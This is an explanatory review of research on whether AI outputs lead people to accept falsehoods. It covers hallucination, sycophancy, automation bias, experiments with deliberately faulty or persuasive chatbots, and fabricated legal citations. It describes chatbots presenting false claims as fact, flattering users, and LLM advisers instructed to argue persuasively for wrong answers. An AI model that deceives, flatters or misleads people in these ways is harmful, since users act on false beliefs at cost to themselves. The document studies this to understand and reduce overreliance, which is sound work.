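# Can AI outputs lead people to believe things they would otherwise reject?

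## What counts as being fooled by an AI, and how is it measured?

Chatbots and other generative AI tools produce answers, advice and arguments, and some are false. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how often people accept the false ones, and what they would have thought or done without the tool.

In March 2025, Australian marketing strategist Mark Pollard got stuck at a Chilean airport and missed a conference because ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had wrongly told him he didn't need a visa (OECD, *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, 2025). Matt Thistlethwaite, Australia's assistant minister for foreign affairs, retold the story without naming Pollard in a radio interview transcribed by the foreign affairs department (DFAT, *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, 2026). He pointed travellers to Smartraveller, the government's travel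 site, which has visa information. Pollard would probably have rejected ChatGPT's answer after a few minutes on that site.

### Why fluent text can be false

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model is adjusted until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of existing writing. Fine-tuning then makes it helpful, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the training favours those they rate highly.

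Next-word prediction favours plausible continuations, which need not be true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows patterns that a large enough model learns, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that even if the training text contains no errors, mistakes are unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in it, but not on recurring regularities such as grammar. A model can therefore hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact, while writing grammatical English.

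Most tests of models make this worse by counting only right answers. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that leaves the answer blank earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank lower on accuracy alone, with 22% right, but it got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer 52%.

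Nor does the wording reliably give a guess away. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But a reader who took the absence of a hedge as a good sign would still have gone wrong two times in five. (The missing details pushed these error rates up; the same questions in full produced fewer mistakes.)

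Researchers disagree about whether developers can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid hallucinating on every input, whereas OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both may be right, since a model that declined often enough to avoid hallucinating would not be very useful.

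*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so fine-tuning on their ratings pushes a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. In experiments on personal advice, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. While a hallucination introduces a new falsehood, sycophancy can strengthen a false belief the person already holds. This connects it to self-deception, which is forming or keeping a false belief because one wants it to be true or because of how one handles the evidence.

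### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgment. Psychologists were writing about it in the 1990s. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong output, as Pollard did, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Pollard would have made an omission error by asking for a trip checklist, receiving one that left out the visa, and flying. Most of the experiments reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) gave people a wrong answer or suggestion, so they detect commission errors and reveal much less about omission errors.

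Overreliance is accepting an AI output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely, and does not always match what people do. The paper notes that a person may also overrely by mistake, or to avoid responsibility for the decision. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a source, or in themselves, matches how often that source or person is right.

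"Fooled" is best taken to mean led to believe something false, whether or not it was foolish to believe it. Someone who follows a source that is right 95 times in 100 will accept five errors and may still be acting sensibly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to remove this complication by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got such details wrong. Deferring to it was therefore not a good policy, but it may understandably have seemed like one to participants, since the stronger models that the researchers also tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

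*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the narrower term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. The term describes how a person arrives at an answer, so it applies whether the answer is correct or false.

### Answer, belief, confidence, action

Experiments measure four different outcomes, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others. In Pollard's case, the four outcomes would be what he would have said if asked whether he needed a visa, whether he believed that answer, how sure he was, and what he did (he flew).

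A participant's answer is the easiest measure to record but the weakest evidence of belief, because someone in an online study may type the chatbot's answer just to fill in the box. To measure belief, researchers ask how true a claim seems or where a person stands on an issue, often before and after an exchange with the AI. Salvi and colleagues measured the change in stated opinion this way in a debate experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review. Participants usually rate their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers can also measure actions, such as which car someone chooses after a search. Some actions are closer to decisions about the tool itself. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research", but that choice doesn't show what they thought of the claim the system had judged.

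Confidence ratings can help show whether people believe their answers or are just filling them in, provided that researchers ask at the right moment. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues asked after every answer. When nothing was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers dropped from 28% to 10%. This makes it unlikely that people were copying down answers they privately doubted. Shaw and Nave's first experiment also found higher confidence with AI (77.0 against 65.3), but participants were asked only once, at the end, about all the answers together. About half of the AI's answers were right, so the rise cannot be attributed to the false ones.

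Studies mostly don't record the steps between an AI's output and any of these outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly every study they review measures reliance, and few measure skepticism directly. Without a measure of skepticism, researchers can't distinguish a person who suspected an error, looked for it and failed to find it from one who never suspected an error.

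### Would they have rejected it otherwise?

In the strict sense, an AI output has fooled someone if they accept a falsehood they would have rejected without it. Pollard's story cannot establish this, because he might have assumed on his own that he needed no visa, and nobody can rerun his trip without the chatbot. Researchers have two standard ways to estimate what would have happened without the AI output.

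One way to measure whether people are fooled is to have them answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. This shows who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a careful study includes a group that answers twice unaided. Warren and colleagues list answering first as a technique for reducing overreliance, called cognitive forcing, so results from this design may understate how often people are fooled when they go straight to the chatbot.

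Researchers can instead randomly assign people to get no AI, correct output or faulty output. The groups are then alike on average, so a difference in their results comes from the AI. This method shows the net number of people the output swayed, but not which people.

An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison group is for. Of 100 people who answer a question alone, 60 get it right. Another 100 similar people see a wrong answer from a chatbot first, and only 40 get it right. If the 60 who go wrong all give the chatbot's answer, the follow rate is 60%, and a headline could announce that the AI fooled most people. But 40 would have been wrong anyway. The advice moved 20 people off a right answer, which is a third of those who had one to lose, and the follow rate overstates the damage threefold. (Strictly, 20 is a net figure. If the odd advice made five others think harder and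 get the question right, then 25 people lost a right answer.)

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people in a laboratory seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose items each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to work with an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

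| Measure when the chatbot was faulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, among trials where people consulted the chatbot | 79.8% |
| Wrong advice followed, among all trials (people consulted on 52.8% of them) | about 42% |
| Fall in correct answers compared with people working alone (45.8% to 31.5%) | 14.3 points |

All three figures are correct, but only the fall in correct answers measures how many right answers people lost because of the faulty chatbot. This fall is much smaller than the follow rate, partly because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are already tempted to give, and people working alone already got more than half wrong. Comparing only those who consulted the chatbot with the group that had no chatbot would also be unfair, because people chose whether to consult it, and those who trusted AI more did so more often.

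But a drop in accuracy can miss people whom the AI misled. Suppose that, in the invented example, 15 of the 40 people who "would have been wrong anyway" would have admitted they didn't know if they hadn't used the AI. They now believe something false too, so the number of people fooled rises from 20 to 35. Marcoccia and colleagues allowed for this by letting people decline any question. In one of their experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. A study that forces everyone to answer cannot detect this change, so its drop in accuracy may undercount the people fooled, just as its follow rate overcounts them.

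What a study measures also depends on its comparison group. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, faulty output lowered scores by 14.3 points compared with no AI, and by 39.5 points compared with correct output from the same chatbot. The second figure is larger because it adds the help people got from right answers to the harm from wrong ones. "No AI" can mean different things. In a medical trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, Bean and colleagues let the comparison group use whatever resources they normally would, which is closer to everyday life than solving a puzzle alone. Studies of writing need a baseline for measuring influence too. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, scored every text on how similar it was to an AI suggestion, including texts by people who had not seen the suggestion, because two people writing about the same short story will share some words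 anyway.

### Preregistration and effect size

In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction. Marcoccia and colleagues registered the prediction that paying people for accuracy would make them more willing to decline a question, but less so when they had AI advice. They report that three experiments failed to show that difference. Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can see the changes. Sadi and colleagues, who registered their plan before scoring any answers, list nine departures from it. In one, they relabelled 247 replies after finding that both raters had marked requests for clarification as errors.

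Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the confidence gap was 11.7 points and the spread was roughly 22, which gives 0.54 on Hedges' g, a close variant of d. For percentages they use Cohen's h, which is read on much the same scale. They report 0.81 for faulty against correct advice, and this is the figure in the abstract. The same formula gives only about 0.3 for faulty advice against no AI.

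## How often do people follow an AI that is wrong?

In most experiments, people who consult a chatbot and get a wrong answer adopt it more than half the time. The rate ranges from about 20% to more than 90%, depending mainly on how sure people were beforehand and whether they found out if the chatbot's earlier answers were right.

### Puzzles with a planted wrong answer

The laboratory experiment by Shaw and Nave described above was the first of three, all preregistered, with 1,372 participants in total. All three used the same seven puzzles and the same secretly rigged assistant, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which ran in a chat window on the survey page. Participants could ask it anything, and it gave a short rationale with each answer, right or wrong.

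In the first experiment, a faulty chatbot lowered scores from 45.8% to 31.5%, while a correct one raised them to 71.0%. When people opened the chat, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They still rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as correct ones, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, gives this paper's follow rate as 80%, while Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, gives it as 73%. Both figures are in the paper. The 79.8% covers only the first experiment, while the 73.2% pools all the experiments, including the groups that had a time limit or earned money for right answers. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong advice and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Both follow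 rates leave out trials on which people did not consult the chatbot. Osmani's wording, "on trials where the AI was wrong", omits that condition, so the 73% sounds like a share of all such trials, which would be roughly half as large.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure by giving 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). The pooled analysis found more surrender to the chatbot under time pressure, but the result was barely statistically significant, so the evidence that time pressure made people more credulous is weak. Among people who used the chatbot at least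 twice, those with the time limit got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither money nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of all advice.

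| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised scores with a faulty chatbot by about 15 points, but they raised scores without a chatbot by about 22. Compared with working alone, people scored 11.7 points lower with faulty advice in the ordinary group and 18.7 points lower in the paid group. These differences are imprecise because the baseline comes from a single puzzle per person, but they give no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss. Motivated people resisted more bad advice, but they also did better alone, so they had more right answers that bad advice could change.

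The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money probably has some effect on its own. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers to their questions about films and penalised wrong ones, people asked for AI advice less and followed it less. They also admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer as they gave it. Their confidence averaged 82.2 out of 100 on puzzles where the chatbot was available and 77.5 on the one where it wasn't. More confident answers were more often correct, but confidence did not differ measurably between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong.

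Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more followed the AI's wrong answers more often. People who did well on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, followed them less often.

### Advisers with a track record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how good a chatbot is by using it repeatedly. In four preregistered experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Participants got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

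They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an "advisor" and answered those again. The advisor was an LLM (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments), which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth question to measure the effect of this record. The instructions warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

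In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, with average confidence just over 20%. On that question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 128 students in the second experiment got no such feedback, and they switched at about the same rate whatever the adviser's record: 90%, 88% and 89%.

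The third experiment is a better test of whether people can be fooled, because the students started with a firm view to give up. For each of 420 students, Jones and colleagues picked a fifth question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, as before, while others saw only a static one-line hint that named an answer as correct and gave no reasons.

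| Students who gave up a right answer on the fifth question | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students clearly learned whom to trust, but that trust carried over to the adviser's first error. After being right four times in a row, the adviser talked 67% of students out of a correct answer that they were almost certain of. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded slightly more students (48%) than the one that had been right (38%), though the gap is small enough to be chance.

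Averaged over all conditions, 42% of students gave up their answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a static hint. Jones and colleagues estimate that under 3% would have switched by chance, given how confident the students were. The adviser's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations, which suggests that students were learning how reliable the advice was rather than forming a special bond with a chatbot. The conversation had a persuasive effect beyond that of the adviser's record.

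Feedback this quick and clear is rare outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. Pollard learned at the airport that the advice he had followed was wrong, but the effects of advice about diet or careers can take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of many other things.

Students without feedback showed some resistance to bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer they disagreed with, and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. But resisting it on one question did not make them more wary on the next. Even students who knew the adviser was bad did not always act on that knowledge. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it 61% of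 the time. Trust and reliance differed here too, but in an unusual direction, because people relied on an adviser they said they did not trust.

The fourth experiment compared an LLM, this time GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. The participants were 386 adults recruited online, and those who received advice always got feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people were misled, because they include conversations in which the adviser was right or had agreed with the person from the start. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the last question, the LLM succeeded 63% of the time and human advisers 33%. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the subjects, so this shows that people follow a chatbot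 more than a stranger, but it is little evidence of how a chatbot compares with an expert such as a physics teacher. Mistaking the LLM for a human doesn't explain why people followed it, since 94% of those who had talked to it correctly guessed that it was an AI.

The truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, but not by much. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result, and found that LLMs won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. They estimated that this advantage was larger for people who were more confident in their own answer, at about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure and 17 points for someone 90% sure. High confidence is still an unreliable defence, because it was fairly rare (21% of all first answers) and 45% of those highly confident answers were wrong. With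 static hints, the truth had no advantage.

These rates probably overstate how often people follow an ordinary chatbot that makes an unintended mistake. The adviser was trying to persuade, and on the last question it always disagreed with the participant. Participants earned nothing for being right, and the researchers measured belief only immediately after the conversation. But Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave only an answer and a short rationale, and people who consulted it followed its errors at similar or higher rates.

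### When the evidence is one click away

People in these experiments could check the AI only against their own reasoning. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Pierri and colleagues also gave participants the source. They asked 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about news and history videos, such as what the thieves dropped in the 2025 Louvre robbery. The videos were on the same screen as the questions, and none was longer than about four minutes. Two groups also had a chat assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in all three rounds of questions. For the other, it was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning.

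With longer videos, up to 51.3% of participants accepted the deceptive assistant's answer without checking it against the video. Only about 20% of the answers people gave in that round without watching the relevant part were correct. People who had no assistant and skipped the relevant part got about half right, partly because some had watched other parts or already knew something about the topic. The difference between these two groups was 29 points for short videos and 32 for long ones. Among people who watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones.

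People chose whether to watch the video, and having an assistant made many more skip it, so the people who skipped it may differ between groups in other ways too. Random assignment to an assistant still supports the main result, because deception lowered accuracy even when Møller and colleagues analysed watchers and skippers together.

A minority did become suspicious of the deceptive assistant. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then went to the video for 15.7% of answers when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. For long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%. But average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one.

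People also had good reason to rely on the assistant. When it was helpful, people who skipped the video finished sooner and did almost as well as those who watched it. Over the three rounds, the share of answers that people took straight from the assistant rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones.

### Doctors and lawyers

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions in those subjects correctly, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Few of them were experts by any professional standard, so professionals, who know more and have more at stake, might still do better.

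*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians access to the original recommendations and the other half access to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

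Three other physicians, who did not know which group was which, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The accuracy of participants' first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those three, the whole difference came from the other three, where the adjusted loss was about 28 points. But the trial compared flawed AI advice with correct AI advice, not with no AI, so we don't know how many of the six patients these physicians would have diagnosed correctly alone. Some of them may have gone wrong only because they lacked good advice. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training,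 so the trial shows that the training didn't make them immune to bad advice, but not whether it helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians.

An older kind of study suggests that experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The review reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Each suggestion was just a category on a scale, with no chatbot or argument, and the first ten were always right, much as in the video study.

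The best-known cases outside experiments involve lawyers. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, and most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, discusses what those cases do and do not show. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*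 reports that a federal judge in an insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, after finding fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings.

Invented citations are unusually good evidence of what people would otherwise have rejected, because anyone who looks for an invented court case in a legal database will fail to find it. Most of these people would have rejected the citation if they had looked it up. It is less clear whether they believed the citations. Some probably trusted the chatbot, while others may have filed the document without reading it closely or thinking about whether the cases were real.

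The count also doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake. It includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. That number must be large. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work.

### Is it sensible to follow anyway?

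One objection to these experiments is that their AIs were wrong far more often than today's chatbots are on most questions people ask them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, the deceptive video assistant was wrong more than 90% of the time in its last round, and the adviser in Jones and colleagues' third experiment was wrong every time on the decisive question. Participants who have learned from daily use that chatbots are usually right may be following a good rule in a setting where researchers have arranged for it to fail.

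Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough wrong answers to study. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments had been wrong only once in a hundred times, all 9,593 trials would have produced fewer than 100 wrong answers. But because the errors are planted, a follow rate of 80% is the chance that someone accepts an answer given that they asked for it and it is wrong, not the chance that a chatbot will fool someone on a given day.

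Shaw and Nave's own results can be used to work out when having the chatbot pays. In the first experiment, access to it raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, the average change in accuracy is

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15.

This is positive when *p* is greater than 15/40, or 37.5%. The sabotaged chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and people who used it still got about 51% of answers correct on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same figures would give about 69%.

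So people can gain overall and still be fooled on particular questions. If a chatbot were wrong on 50 of 1,000 such puzzles, people working alone would get about 23 of those 50 right, and people with the chatbot about 16. On the other 950, the chatbot would raise the number of right answers from about 435 to about 675. Most people would accept losing 7 right answers to gain 240, but in those seven cases the chatbot would still have led someone to a false answer that they would have rejected without it. People could avoid that loss and keep the gain only if they could tell which of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and their confidence ratings suggest that they mostly can't.

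The 37.5% figure depends on how good people are at the task to begin with, so it is not a general threshold. In the third experiment, the same calculation puts the break-even point at about 31% for people without pay or feedback and about 53% for people with both, who were much better at the task on their own. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore did not help the second group on average, and may have slightly harmed their performance. By the same logic, a competent lawyer needs a much more accurate assistant to benefit than a layperson does.

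The calculation also assumes that people treat a reliable chatbot the same way as an unreliable one, and they probably don't. In the video study, people used the assistant more as the rounds went on, and in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a perfect record, confirmed by feedback, made the next error more convincing. As models improve, errors should become rarer, but each one may be more likely to be believed. Even so, someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would score 95% instead of 46%, despite losing all 23 of the right answers they had on the questions it got wrong.

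A more serious problem is that real AI errors aren't random. Shaw and Nave's software in effect tossed a coin to decide whether to give a right or wrong answer to each puzzle, whereas real models make more mistakes on isolated facts, such as a pet's birthday, than on regular patterns, such as grammar. A chatbot's average reliability across everything a person asks can therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular question.

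Finally, the calculation gives every answer equal weight. When Pollard asked about his visa, a right answer would have saved him a few minutes on a government website, but the wrong one made him miss a conference. If losing a right answer does ten times as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even point in the first experiment rises from 37.5% to about 86%. If it does a hundred times as much, the chatbot has to be right more than 98% of the time to break even, so it makes sense to spend a few minutes checking the website.

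## Why does a wrong answer from an AI seem right?

Researchers have several explanations for why people so often can't tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. People may not look at the evidence that contradicts the answer. They may trust a computer more than they would trust a person, or take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Or they may have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

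These explanations predict different things. If people fail to look for contrary evidence, showing it to them should help. If they defer to computers, they should follow the same advice more often when they think a computer produced it. If fluency misleads them, a longer or more confidently worded version of the same answer should be more convincing. And if they are saving effort, they should check more when mistakes have serious consequences or checking is easy.

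### Cockpit computers

In 1999, psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up while pressing buttons whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

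The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average (65%). Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (88.7) than students without it (83.7).

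The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that Skitka and her colleagues compared this to social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than alone. But the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

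Skitka then tested whether the students had seen the gauges and believed the computer anyway, or had not looked. Seventy other students read about an imaginary emergency in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they usually went with whichever source was more reliable. A similar study about a car's warning system had the same result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. This evidence is indirect, because the students reading about an emergency had nothing else to do, and the written scenario put both sources in plain view.

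Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

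Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argued that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's students fit this account well, because their joystick task never stopped. But the account implies that people with only one task should be much harder to mislead, and experiments with chatbots haven't shown that. Shaw and Nave's participants had one puzzle in front of them and, in the first experiment, no time limit, yet when they asked for advice and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

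### Trusting algorithms too little

People sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when it forecast better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation. People who estimated a number and then received advice moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

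The two findings are compatible because only Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make errors. Logg's participants had to rely on their general opinion of algorithms. People may judge a computer's errors harshly because they expect it to be nearly perfect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite other studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less afterwards.

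Chatbot users often never find out that an answer was wrong, so algorithm aversion has little chance to develop. Jones and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since an adviser's record clearly affected how often students took its advice only when they found out the correct answers.

Logg's experiments are also fairly direct evidence that people treat machines as more objective or accurate than other people, because the advice was the same and only its supposed source changed. But Skitka's students showed no such preference once they knew how reliable each source was. People may therefore rely on the fact that a computer produced an answer when they don't know how accurate it is.

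### Long and confident answers

When a person explains something clearly, listeners reasonably infer that the person understands it, because a good explanation is hard to fake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, as described by Welzel and Vincent, call such signals "mental proofs". An LLM can produce them without the understanding they normally indicate. A customer-service bot, for example, can acknowledge a mistake, apologise and promise to fix it, just as a sorry employee would. Welzel and Vincent suggest that users therefore attribute understanding or intent to the AI and accept its suggestions with little scrutiny. This is plausible, but their experiment measured how much people's writing resembled the AI's suggestions, not what people thought the AI understood.

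The effect of the wording itself is easier to test. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and researchers can use these to calculate its confidence that an answer is right, a number users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues did this for three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). They then showed each participant 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

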